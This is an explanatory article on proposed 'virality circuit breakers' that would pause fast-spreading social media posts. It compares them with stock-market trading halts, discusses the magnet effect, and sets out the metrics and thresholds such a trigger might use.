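# Virality circuit breakers: automatic limits on fast-spreading posts, their effects and their legitimacy

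## What a virality circuit breaker is and where the idea came from

A virality circuit breaker is a rule that automatically restricts a social media post's spread once some measure of that spread crosses a threshold. The name comes from stock exchanges, which pause trading when prices fall by a set percentage. The social media version drew wide attention in August 2020, when false claims about Covid-19 were reaching millions of people before the large platforms' moderators acted on them.

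A recent example was *Plandemic*, a 26-minute video that the producer Mikki Willis put online on 4 May 2020. In it Judy Mikovits, a discredited scientist, made false claims about the coronavirus, masks and vaccines. First Draft, a group that worked against misinformation, reported more than eight million views within a week. Ellen Goodman and Karen Kornbluh gave the same figure that August in *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*. Other counts are higher. Funke (2020), in *Fact-checking ‘Plandemic’*, put the total at tens of millions after four days. The counts presumably differ because they include different copies and platforms.

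Accounts of the removal also differ. Goodman and Kornbluh write that YouTube, Facebook and Twitter all took the video down. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Distributed Amplification* gives a more detailed timeline, in which Facebook and YouTube removed it by 6 May but Twitter only dropped two related hashtags from its search and trends pages. If that timeline is right, moderators took about two days, which was too long. The film's website had a download button and asked visitors to upload the video to all their favourite platforms, and dozens of copies appeared on YouTube even after the company tried to remove the original. Corrections also lagged. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Virality Project (US)* dates the video's viral phase to 5–7 May and most of the debunking to 6–12 May.

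### How a post spreads

When a user reshares a post, their followers or group can see it, and some of them reshare it in turn. Linking each reshare to the post or reshare it came from produces a diffusion tree, with the original post at the root.

Goodman and Kornbluh describe this growth with a term from epidemiology, R-naught, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. For a post, the equivalent is the average number of new reshares that each reshare brings about. Suppose the number is 2. The tenth round of sharing then contains 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, reshares. At 1.5 the tenth round contains about 58, and at anything below 1 the rounds shrink until the spread dies out. A fairly small reduction early on therefore makes a very large difference later, which is most of the case for acting early. (Real posts do not keep to a constant rate, since audiences overlap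 and interest fades.)

*Plandemic* spread through more than one tree, though, because each new upload started another. The Casebook also traces separate bursts to a Facebook group of about 25,000 followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, a campaign group called Reopen Alabama with about 36,000 members, and a doctor with about 500,000 followers. A rule that counted the reshares of one post would have missed much of this spread.

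Posts spread by two routes, reshares and recommendation. Algorithms called recommender systems choose and order what each user sees, and they largely determine who hears a given speaker, as Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Facebook's system rewards engagement, according to MPR News' *Can circuit breakers stop viral rumors on Facebook, Twitter?* (2020), so a post that collects many shares, comments and likes appears in more people's feeds, where it can collect more.

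Amplification is the extra reach that a platform's ranking or recommendation gives a post. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform regulation at Stanford, lists search results, the order of posts in a newsfeed and recommended items on YouTube as examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*. Some writers use the word more loosely. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* points out that users amplify one another by passing things on, and that journalists are also said to amplify the issues they report on. The narrower sense is more useful here because a platform can stop amplifying a post and still let every user share it.

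Demotion does the opposite. The platform shows a post lower in feeds, or to fewer people, without removing it. Facebook did this in September 2020, when rumours spread that left-wing activists had started the wildfires in Oregon. MPR News reports that the company put warnings on some posts that its fact-checkers had found false and reduced their distribution. It began removing such posts on 12 September, at least three days after the claims started to circulate, and by then hundreds of thousands of people had seen them. Facebook demoted the posts after they had been fact-checked, whereas a circuit breaker would restrict a post first and leave the checking until afterwards.

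Friction is any design feature that makes sharing slower or harder, such as an extra click, a warning screen or a limit on how many chats can receive a forwarded message. Platforms have spent years removing friction because easy sharing keeps people engaged, and engagement sells advertising. Simpson and Conner (2020), in *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation*, use the term more broadly. They call changes that users can see "front-end" friction and changes to the ranking algorithms "back-end" friction, which includes what others would call demotion.

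### From trading floors to platforms

Writers were comparing social networks with fast electronic markets well before Facebook tested a way to slow the spread of posts. In Ribbonfarm's *There are bots. Look around* (2017), Renée DiResta, a former trader at Jane Street, compared them at length with high-frequency trading, in which computers place very large numbers of orders at great speed and hold what they buy only briefly. Some traders abused this through "quote stuffing", flooding a stock with orders and cancellations to slow down and confuse everyone else. DiResta saw the same tactic in networks of bots that flood a hashtag. She also thought that activity on a network built for fast sharing could escalate out of control, much as programmed sell orders set off more programmed sell orders on Black Monday in 1987. She proposed an industry-funded self-regulatory body, like the one that helped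 to police high-frequency trading, but did not propose halts.

The proposal for a brake came a few months later, in October 2017, when Nieman Reports published *Tim O’Reilly on ways to put the brakes on “fake news”*, a book excerpt by the technology publisher. It describes an idea from Krishna Bharat, the engineer who founded Google News. Algorithms could act as "a kind of circuit breaker" on suspicious posts that are gaining momentum, pausing them while people gather evidence. In Bharat's example, a platform that wants to have dealt with a false story by the time it reaches 10,000 shares might flag it at 1,000, so that human evaluators have time to study it. MPR News credits Goodman with proposing the circuit breaker first, but Bharat's version is more than two years older. The excerpt gives it only one paragraph and doesn't compare it to trading halts.

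Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, supplied the parallel and a theory behind it. Her essay *Digital Information Fidelity and Friction*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in February 2020, starts from the fact that American law lets governments do little about most falsehoods and so relies on listeners to sort true from false. Goodman argues that platform design weakens this ability through endless scrolling, autoplay and effortless sharing, and that labels and disclosures cannot compensate at the volume and speed of online traffic. She concludes that the remaining option is to slow the traffic in ways that do not depend on what anyone says.

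Goodman suggests communication delays, taxes on data or advertising, and what she calls "virality disruptors", which would require platforms to disrupt traffic once a message reached a certain threshold of circulation. A person would then check the message against the law and the platform's own standards. "Substitute volatility for virality", Goodman writes, and the idea resembles the stock market's circuit breakers. She quotes the New York Stock Exchange's explanation that these are meant to give investors "time to assimilate incoming information".

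On an exchange, traders use the pause. In Goodman's scheme, readers may benefit from the delay, but moderators also use it to decide what happens to the post. Later proposals put more emphasis on the moderators' use of the pause.

Erin Simpson and Adam Conner took up the idea in an August 2020 report for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. They credit Goodman with the market parallel but narrow the proposal to fast-growing posts about the coronavirus that show signs of misinformation. A post might resemble claims that fact-checkers had already rejected, be trending in groups where such claims often spread, or come from an account that repeatedly publishes them. Their circuit breaker would limit only amplification, keeping the post out of recommendations and trending lists until moderators had reviewed it. Users could still post and message it, perhaps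 with a notice that nobody had yet checked it. Simpson and Conner want platforms to test the markers on past cases first, and they worry that labels on unchecked posts could cast doubt on accurate ones.

In the same week, Goodman and Kornbluh, who directed a programme on technology and democracy at the German Marshall Fund, published their article in Slate. They proposed a simpler trigger and a stronger restriction. The trigger would count only interactions, and they suggested 100,000 within 12 hours on Facebook as a starting point. The platform would then block resharing and tell anyone who tried to share the post that it was under review. People could still view it or pass on a screenshot. If reviewers found that the post violated platform policy or posed a risk to the public interest, the platform could remove it; otherwise sharing would resume.

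By then *Plandemic* had a sequel, *Indoctornation*, which Willis released on 18 August after weeks of promotion. The promotion gave Facebook time to block the link and Twitter time to attach a warning to it, and the film drew a far smaller audience than the original. Goodman and Kornbluh took the contrast as an argument for automation, since most hoaxes aren't announced in advance. Their better example is a July video promoting hydroxychloroquine as a cure for Covid-19, which by their account reached 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours.

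That same week, Engadget's *Facebook is reportedly testing a ‘virality circuit breaker’ to stop misinformation* relayed a report from The Interface, the journalist Casey Newton's newsletter. According to the newsletter, Facebook said it was piloting an approach resembling a virality circuit breaker and planned to roll it out soon. Facebook called the tool a "viral content review system", according to Roberts (2020), in *Facebook’s new tool to stop fake news is a game changer*. Roberts wrote in mid-October that Facebook had been testing it for several months, so the work may well have begun before the think tank's report appeared.

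### Four designs under one name

By the end of August 2020 the phrase covered three rather different mechanisms, and writers on the subject usually discuss a fourth alongside them.

The simplest circuit breaker is a numerical cap. Once a post reaches a certain count, it stops spreading or spreads only slowly, regardless of its content and without any review. Goodman and Kornbluh mention such a cap as something Twitter might adopt if it were starting over. Simpson and Conner describe a similar rule on WhatsApp, where users can forward a message to only one chat if it has already been forwarded many times.

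A review pause also starts when a post crosses a numerical threshold, whatever the post says, but it lasts until someone has judged the content, which determines how the pause ends. Goodman's essay describes this design, and it is the main proposal in the Slate article.

A suspicion pause requires both a surge and some sign of falsehood. Bharat's sketch describes this kind of pause, and so does the summary of the Simpson and Conner report. A later passage in that report is looser and would let any fast-growing post "believed to be related to the coronavirus" trigger the pause, even an accurate one from a hospital.

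Standing friction applies to every post all the time. In 2017, O'Reilly proposed one example, a prompt asking users whether they really want to share a link they do not appear to have read. Goodman's essay cites a more drastic one from the columnist Farhad Manjoo, who would make everybody wait a day before sharing anything. Standing friction has no threshold, so it is not strictly a circuit breaker. It belongs in the comparison because it also slows sharing, without singling out any post.

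These designs differ in whether they have a volatility-keyed trigger, one that responds to a sudden change in attention, whatever the post's content. A review pause that starts after a set number of interactions in 12 hours clearly has one. A numerical cap responds to surges if the platform counts only shares from the past few hours. If it counts every share since publication, a post that gathers readers slowly over a year will also reach the cap. Goodman's original phrase, "a threshold of circulation", fits either way of counting. A suspicion pause is not volatility-keyed, because a surge alone does not start it, and standing friction has no trigger.

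"I'm not sure there is consensus on what counts as a 'circuit breaker,'" Keller said in New_ Public's newsletter piece *Stopping viral toxicity before it starts*. She had mostly heard the term used for purely quantitative caps, which would hold back dangerous lies but also the next hit musician or activist campaign. The piece put her remark in a footnote and followed the usage it found in the press, where the term meant software that identifies likely misinformation.

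The design of a brake affects how many false positives it produces. A false positive is a post that the brake catches even though the post breaks no rule and is not of the kind the brake exists to stop. A numerical cap aimed at lies will produce false positives constantly, because plenty of popular posts are harmless. A suspicion pause may produce fewer, but only if someone chooses good markers for it. A decisive objection to one design can therefore fail to apply to another, and a favourable result for one is weak evidence for the rest.

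A post's virality doesn't show whether it has merit. Narayanan (2023) observes in *Introducing Visualizing Virality* that the same mechanics can spread a movement against injustice or a piece of misinformation. Whether any of these brakes is justified therefore depends on how it affects the spread of posts in practice, whose posts it slows, who sets the threshold, and who is accountable for mistakes.

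## How stock market trading halts work and how far the comparison goes

American stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts in 1988, almost three decades before Bharat suggested something similar for posts. Economists have argued about the halts' effects for much of that time.

### The market-wide halt, step by step

The American halt that Goodman borrowed stops trading across the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large companies, falls far enough below its close on the previous trading day. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three levels. A fall of 7% (Level 1) stops trading for at least 15 minutes, a fall of 13% (Level 2) stops it for at least another 15, and a fall of 20% (Level 3) closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close, only Level 3 applies.

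Suppose the index closed yesterday at 6,000. Level 1 is then 5,580, Level 2 is 5,220 and Level 3 is 4,800. If the index falls to 5,580 at 11:00 a.m., trading stops until at least 11:15. The Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day, so if the index recovers to 5,700 and then drops below 5,580 again, trading continues unless it reaches 5,220. If the index first reaches 5,580 at 3:30 p.m., trading also continues, but a fall to 4,800 at that time closes the market until the next trading day.

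The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how market-wide trading halts work. The exchanges formed the group, with advisers from large trading firms, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked them to review the halts of March 2020. Before trading starts, a central data service publishes the day's three thresholds. From 9:30 a.m. the service checks the index every second and sends out a message when the index reaches a threshold. The exchanges then halt trading in more than 9,000 securities, and the options markets stop too.

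Trading restarts with an auction for each stock. During the pause, traders can enter and cancel orders, and at the end the exchange that lists the stock tries to match them at a single price. On the New York Stock Exchange, a firm responsible for orderly trading in that stock can run the auction by hand, which may take longer than the 15-minute pause. On its electronic sister exchanges, the price has to fall within preset limits. If it can't, the system widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. A stock still halted at 3:50 p.m. doesn't trade again until the closing auction.

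The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times, with the SEC's approval. They introduced the first version after Black Monday, 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 companies, lost 22.6% in a day. This version stopped trading when the Dow fell by 250 points and again at 400, which in 1988 meant falls of 12% and 19%. Share prices then rose for a decade, and the exchanges did not raise the thresholds enough to match. By 27 October 1997 the first threshold had increased to 350 points, but it still stopped trading that day after a fall of only 4.54%. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

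The exchanges switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which turned out to be too high. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. The present thresholds date from 2012. A platform that limits posts after a fixed number of shares could repeat the mistake of the 250-point rule, because the same number would catch more ordinary posts if the platform grew.

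### Pauses for single stocks

A platform could match a market-wide trading halt only by switching off sharing for everybody. A separate American rule for single stocks, limit up-limit down, is much closer to a brake on one post. It was a response to the flash crash, when a few stocks traded for a penny a share.

The rule puts a price band around each stock's average price over the past five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies' shares and wider for many smaller or cheaper ones. If a share with a 5% band has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. When the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes in that stock only.

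Because the band moves with the price, a stock could lose 30% over an afternoon without a pause if it fell gradually. Only a sudden move stops trading under this rule, so it is a better match for a trigger based on volatility than the market-wide halt is. The market-wide halt measures the decline from the previous day's close and can stop trading after hours of slow decline, as it did on 18 March 2020.

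Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, concluded that pausing a stock may do little for trading in that stock, but that in a falling market it helps keep trouble from spreading to other stocks. A brake on one post probably would not contain trouble in the same way, because people can upload a blocked video again, while shareholders can't issue a new copy of a paused share and trade that instead.

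### Arguments for and against halting

The argument for trading halts starts from the fact that buyers and sellers do not all arrive at the same moment. In a panic, orders to sell can arrive faster than potential buyers notice them, and the price then falls below what those buyers would have paid. *Critical Market Crashes*, a 2003 survey by the physicist Didier Sornette, explains that a pause gives brokers time to reach their clients, ask for new instructions and collect more cash from those who have borrowed. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such plunges to bank runs, in which each person rushes to withdraw money because others might do so first.

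But a halt also takes away the chance to sell, and people who expect to lose that chance may use it early. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) traces this objection to a 1994 paper by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, who argued that traders with a pressing need to trade would do so earlier, when fewer people stood ready to take the other side. Darren Sissons, a Canadian fund manager, made the same point in *Can Circuit Breakers Calm a Market Panic?* (Barhat, 2020). He thought one halt could help but repeated halts would make investors afraid of missing their chance.

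Another objection is that some falls are justified. If a pandemic has made companies worth less, a halt only delays the new price. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the index, and found that prices tended to overshoot the value that the fundamentals supported. They accept that simple, transparent halt rules are appealing, but see a drawback in that such rules stop the market from pricing news as it arrives. According to Sornette's survey, some of the largest losses in the 1987 crash came in countries with strict halts, including France, Switzerland and Israel. That comparison is crude, since those countries differed in many other ways.

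### How a halt can pull prices towards it

The magnet effect is the tendency of prices to move faster towards a halt threshold as they approach it. Chen and colleagues built a model in which this happens without a panicked rush to trade. Two groups of investors trade a stock and a safe bond. One group judges the stock's prospects correctly, while the other's opinion swings with the news. Because they disagree, the more hopeful group borrows from the other to buy extra shares. The market closes for the rest of the day if the stock's price falls to (1 − α) times its opening value, which is a 7% fall when α is 0.07.

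Without a halt, the price in the model is the average of what each group thinks the stock is worth, weighted by the group's wealth. If the optimists value a share at $100, the pessimists value it at $90, and the optimists own nine tenths of the wealth, the price is about $99.

Now suppose the market is about to close. Optimists who have borrowed to buy shares won't be able to sell any until it reopens, and if bad news comes in the meantime they may be unable to repay. They therefore pay off their loans while they still can, by selling shares. The pessimists have to take those shares, and they will do so only at a price that looks right to them. The price drops to $90, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth. (This is why, rather surprisingly, the effect is larger when there are fewer pessimists. With wealth split evenly the price would have started at $95 and had less far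 to fall.)

The optimists can see this coming, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold, and sell more as it gets closer. Their selling pushes the price further towards the threshold. Compared with a market that has no halt, prices are lower throughout the day and more volatile, especially close to the threshold. The price is also more likely to reach the threshold within any given time. This difference is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price falls, until the price is so close that it would have reached the threshold anyway.

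Halts also have a benefit in the model. Closing the market limits how far prices can fall in a day, so a tight threshold makes the widest daily price ranges rarer, even though it makes prices jumpier within the day. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) also examine the effect on investors' welfare in the *Journal of Finance* version, which has the same title. According to an earlier abstract, quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), halts can do good if most trading is irrational speculation, and harm if most of it is a sensible sharing of risk.

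In the model, the market stays shut until the end of the day, whereas an American Level 1 halt lasts 15 minutes. The fear of getting stuck ought to be much weaker when the wait is that short.

To test the model, the researchers used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Halts are too rare to study directly, so they measured how trading changed with the market's distance from the nearest threshold. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility rose at an increasing rate as the market approached a halt. Trading also became heavier and sharp falls more likely. These results fit the model but don't prove a magnet effect, because the market comes within reach of a 7% fall only on turbulent days, when heavy trading and large swings would be expected anyway.

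### March 2020, China and Korea

Before 2020, the American halt had been triggered on only one day, in 1997. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, it was triggered on four days, each time at Level 1. On 9, 12 and 16 March, the index crossed the threshold within six minutes of the opening, and on the 16th within one second. On 18 March, prices fell from mid-morning, and the index crossed the threshold just before 1 p.m.

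The MWCB Working Group judged that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-to-second swings in quoted prices shrank after the reopenings, although for ordinary shares only to the level of other turbulent days that spring.

The group also found no sign of a magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%. On 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. On the other three days it kept falling after the halt, to lows 8% to 10% below the previous close. The group took this to mean that the market was finding its own level, unrelated to either threshold. The WFE, the global trade body for stock exchanges, reached a similar conclusion in its own study, which found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure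 eased afterwards.

The exchanges were assessing their own rule, and their evidence is weaker than their conclusions suggest. Any magnet effect had little time to develop in three of the four halts, which came within minutes of the opening, after prices had already moved overnight. Nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy examined the same episodes and found that the falls did appear to speed up towards the threshold, though prices mostly stabilised later. Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the market neared the halts, and that it would probably have been fine without them.

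There is stronger evidence for a magnet effect in China. After steep falls in 2015, its regulators introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January 2016, the day the rule took effect, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7%. On 7 January it hit both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule that day. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues examined prices, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days and also judged the rule unfavourably.

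The Chinese market might have fallen anyway, but the design gave investors a good reason to sell quickly. After the halt at 5%, they knew that a fall of another two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997. Trading halted when the Dow had fallen 350 points, and a further fall of only 200 points would close the market. The Dow fell that far within 24 minutes of reopening. The MWCB Working Group records the view that the closeness of the two thresholds, and the prospect of closure, may have added to the selling. Under the present American rule, Level 2 is six percentage points beyond Level 1 and halts trading for only another 15 minutes. Chen adds that Chinese share prices normally swing more than American ones, so a 5% threshold was too tight to begin with.

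Many more cases have recently come from South Korea, which halts trading for 20 minutes when its main share index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8% down for one minute. Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) reported that five of the 11 halts to date had occurred in the first half of the year. The year's total had reached ten by 6 November, when trading was halted three minutes after the opening, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

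The Korean halts do not seem to have changed the market's course for long. On the day of a halt in early July, the index recovered some ground and finished 4.9% down, but it lost another 5.4% on the next trading day (Financial News, 2026). Korean brokerages blamed the run of halts on borrowed money and on funds that multiply the daily moves of a single stock. A 20-minute pause can let buyers catch up with sellers, but it can't do much about the borrowing or the funds.

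### Comparing the features

The table sets the two American rules beside the review pause that Goodman and Kornbluh proposed for Facebook.

| Feature | Market-wide halt | Single-stock pause | Review pause on a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close | Price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average | 100,000 interactions within 12 hours |
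| Who has to stop | Everyone, in every stock | Everyone, in one stock | Anyone who wants to reshare one post |
| Public threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, if platforms follow the proposal |
| Direction | Falls only | Rises and falls | Growth only |
| Purpose of the pause | Traders take in news and place orders | The same | Reviewers check the post |
| Judgement of content | None | None | Decides whether sharing resumes |
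| Possible loss | A worse price | A worse price | An audience that has moved on |

The table leaves out a difference in how often the rules would fire. Between 1962 and early 2021, the S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close only 16 times. Goodman and Kornbluh's trigger would, by their own estimate, catch roughly the top 0.01% of posts from public Facebook pages in a 12-hour period, so it would fire every day. An exchange can treat each halt as an emergency and review it at length afterwards, as the Working Group did over many months. A platform would make these decisions routinely, and errors would accumulate even at a low rate.

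The two triggers also measure different things. A share price reflects opposing judgements, because every trade needs both a buyer and a seller, and a 7% fall means that buyers have become scarce at the old price. An interaction count includes everyone who reacted, even those who commented only to object. It also has no baseline like the previous day's closing price, so every successful post looks like a surge because it started from zero.

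Goodman and Kornbluh acknowledge that the exchange's circuit breaker is about "free fall" while theirs is about "exponential growth". The closest equivalent in finance is a brake on rising prices, which some markets have. On 24 November 2026 the Korean exchange suspended computer-driven program trading for five minutes because futures on its index had risen by at least 5%. The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) attributes the rise to optimism about artificial intelligence. The broker Interactive Brokers describes how an American futures exchange briefly paused trading in index futures several times in April 2025 after the good news that tariffs would be paused.

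Only falling prices trigger the American market-wide halt. This is reasonable, because a crash can force investors who bought with borrowed money to sell, which pushes prices down further. A steep fall is therefore a warning sign in itself. But a surge of attention is a warning sign only if something is wrong with the post, and the size of the surge doesn't show whether anything is.

The comparison is also weak on fairness. When the whole market stops, nobody can trade ahead of anyone else, and a single-stock pause stops both buyers and sellers. A brake on one post stops the people who want to share it, while their opponents can keep posting. If two campaigns are arguing about a vote the next day and one campaign's post crosses the threshold, the other gains from the pause whether or not the post was accurate.

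An exchange halts trading without judging whether the sellers had good reasons, and trading resumes after a set time through an auction. When a platform pauses a post for review, the decision to release it depends on its content, so only the trigger is neutral. A numerical cap without review would be closer to a trading halt in this respect, but it would never release a harmless post.

A pause accomplishes less on a platform than in a stock market. During a trading halt, buyers place orders, and an auction turns those orders into a price. Readers who can't share a post produce nothing comparable. They would need a correction, and most corrections of *Plandemic* came days later, so it seems unlikely that one would have appeared during a 15-minute pause.

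Finally, markets can correct mistakes more easily than platforms can. An investor who couldn't sell during a halt still owns the shares and can sell them afterwards, perhaps for less. Exchanges can also cancel trades. In March 2020 the options markets cancelled about 5,000 that had gone through after the halts began. A platform can't undo people's exposure to a false claim, and a post about a demonstration that night may be useless if it is delayed until the next day.

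Regulators approve the thresholds in the American market, and anyone can look them up. On 12 March 2020, within minutes of the Level 1 halt, Fortune (2020) published the S&P 500 levels that would trigger the next two halts, 2,385 and 2,193. Goodman and Kornbluh want platforms to be just as open. But that openness could help people race towards a threshold or stay just below it, since both require knowing roughly where it is.

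### Would people rush to share?

Chen's magnet effect can't simply carry over to posts. In the model, investors sell a risky asset, which pushes its price down towards the threshold. The effect works only downwards and makes a threshold above the current price harder to reach, but a share count always rises towards its threshold. Users who can't reshare a post also don't face bankruptcy, as investors who can't sell might.

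If speech has a magnet effect, it must have another cause, most likely that people who want a message to spread would hurry to share it if they expected a block, much as Subrahmanyam's traders bring their trades forward. They would have to care about the post, know about the brake and see it coming. With a public threshold and a visible share counter, they could tell when to act.

To test for a magnet effect, a platform could apply a brake at 100,000 interactions to a random half of all posts and tell users which ones. If those posts got from 90,000 to 100,000 interactions faster than the others, that would be a magnet effect. If users instead split messages across several posts to stay under the limit, an unusual number of posts would stop just short of it.

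How people respond to a limit would matter for setting the threshold. Goodman and Kornbluh based theirs on how the fastest-growing posts had performed without a circuit breaker. Chen and colleagues warn against setting stock market thresholds from past prices, because halts change how people behave and so happen more often than past data suggest. For posts, the error could go either way, depending on whether people mostly rushed to share before the limit or mostly evaded it.

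Trying to suppress something can draw attention to it. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph of her house on a website. Hardly anyone had looked at the photograph before the lawsuit, but hundreds of thousands of people did in the month after it became news. Such stories are a biased sample, though, because people rarely hear about suppression that works.

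*Plandemic* is more relevant, because people kept uploading copies to YouTube, apparently rushing to save material under threat. But the film was spreading very fast before the platforms acted, so we can't tell from this case how much of its audience came from the removal. Facebook blocked the sequel, which reached far fewer people. That counts against the view that blocking always backfires, although the sequel may also have been less of a novelty.

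The effect of a brake probably depends heavily on whether people notice it. An ordinary user might never notice Simpson and Conner's limit on recommendations unless the platform adds a label. Goodman and Kornbluh's proposed message to people who try to reshare is more honest, but it also alerts the post's supporters that it is in danger. If they share a screenshot instead, that starts a new diffusion tree that the original count misses. An invisible brake would avoid a rush to share the post, but the people it affects would have no way to object.

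The length of the pause may also matter. In China, and in New York in 1997, selling looked most like a rush when traders faced closure for the rest of the day. If people who share posts behave at all similarly, a short pause with a fixed end would make them hurry less than an open-ended review that might end with the post being removed.

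## What sets off the restriction: measures of spread and thresholds

Price is the obvious measure for a stock exchange to watch, but a platform records many numbers for every post, and the posts spreading fastest by one measure are often not the fastest by another. Depending on the measure used, a circuit breaker might stop a television network's clip or a rumour in a small town.

### Six measures of spread

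This example uses two invented posts, each six hours old. A national broadcaster's page posted a clip that had 50,000 interactions an hour ago and has 60,000 now. Its clips usually have about 40,000 at this age. Someone in a small town posted a rumour about the local factory. The rumour had 400 interactions an hour ago and has 1,200 now. This person's posts usually have about 20 at this age. In the table, I(t) is the number of interactions a post has collected t hours after publication.

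| Measure | Formula | Broadcaster's clip | Local rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total interactions | I(t) | 60,000 | 1,200 |
| Interactions per hour | I(t) − I(t − 1) | 10,000 | 800 |
| Growth rate | [I(t) − I(t − 1)] ÷ I(t − 1) | 20% an hour | 200% an hour |
| Growth relative to usual reach | I(t) ÷ expected I(t) | 1.5 | 60 |
| Depth | Number of reshares in the longest chain from the original post | 3 | 12 |
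| Structural virality | Average distance between all pairs of posts in the diffusion tree | 2.1 | 7 |

The clip is far ahead on total interactions and interactions per hour, and the rumour is ahead on everything else.

A threshold based on total interactions picks out the most popular posts of any kind, though often only after most of their audience has seen them. It misses posts that matter only locally. The total also depends on what counts as an interaction. CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook owned, counted reactions, shares and comments but not video views, so a video that millions watched without interacting could have a low total. A platform that counted views instead would get a different list of popular posts. The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) describes a dispute over such measures, which gave different pictures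 of what Facebook's algorithms favoured.

Counting interactions per hour can reveal a burst before the total gets very large. But accounts with huge audiences produce a burst almost every time they post, and a post that spreads steadily for a week may never have an unusually high hourly count.

The growth rate is better at detecting small posts that are taking off, but it is very noisy at the start, when a post that goes from two interactions to six has grown by 200%. Later it understates the spread, because a post with a million interactions that gains 100,000 in an hour has grown by only 10%.

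Comparing a post with the account's usual reach deals with some of this. CrowdTangle divides a post's interactions by the number expected at that age, according to its *How do you calculate overperforming scores*. It calculates the expected number by taking the account's last 100 posts of the same type, dropping the top and bottom quarters and averaging the rest. A post with 100 interactions where 50 would be normal scores 2. NewsWhip, a commercial analytics firm, uses a similar multiple based on the past 30 days. Garmur, King and colleagues describe a minimum count that keeps very small numbers from producing extreme scores, although for Facebook posts it is only five likes and two of most other interactions.

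A measure that compares a post's spread with that of the account's earlier posts catches an unknown person's sudden success. It misses an account that regularly spreads falsehoods to a large audience, because large numbers are normal for that account. New accounts have no history to compare with.

Depth and structural virality describe the shape of the diffusion tree. Depth is easy to compute, but a single long chain can distort it. If 50,000 people reshare a celebrity's post directly and one of them starts a chain of 15 friends, the tree is deep even though nearly everyone got the post from the celebrity. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed structural virality to correct for this. In a tree of n posts, counting the original, the formula is

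v = (sum of the distances d(i, j) over all ordered pairs of posts) ÷ n(n − 1)

where d(i, j) is the number of links on the shortest path between posts i and j. Suppose 100 people reshare a post directly from its author. Each reshare is one link from the original and two links from every other reshare, so the average is 1.98, and it stays just under 2 even with a million reshares. If the 100 reshares instead form a single chain, the average is 34. High values therefore suggest that a post passed from person to person, and values near 2 suggest a broadcast.

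Structural virality can also give odd results. Goel and colleagues point out that two big broadcasts joined by one long chain would score high. A more serious problem for a circuit breaker is that structural virality correlates only weakly with popularity. Goel and colleagues found this in about a billion cases of content spreading on Twitter, and *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* (2026) describes the same pattern in its summary of the field. A trigger based on structural virality would miss many of the most widely seen posts, because those often spread through one very large account.

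### Where the figure of 100,000 came from

The proposed trigger of 100,000 interactions in 12 hours is an average of about 8,300 an hour. Goodman and Kornbluh chose it using NewsWhip's data on the 300 best-performing new posts from public pages in a 12-hour period, and they repeated the analysis for different days. They looked for what they call the "inflection point", where a few posts start to get many more interactions than the rest, and found it at around 100,000.

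Goodman and Kornbluh estimated that the threshold would catch the top 0.01% of page posts. The share is this small because most posts get very little attention, so very few exceed a threshold set where the most popular posts separate from the rest. Setting it there also fit their aim of not throttling too much. Data for verified Twitter accounts looked similar.

The method finds the point where popularity jumps, but it gives no evidence that a post with 110,000 interactions is riskier than one with 90,000. It also leaves out posts by ordinary users, because NewsWhip's data covered only public pages.

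Goodman and Kornbluh think a trigger of 100,000 would often be too high, especially for posts from sites with a poor record, and they expect it to work only alongside other measures. In their view, local falsehoods, such as a false notice about voting, would need lower triggers tied to a place, and YouTube would need its own figure because its numbers differ so much. They think platforms should work out the details because they have better data.

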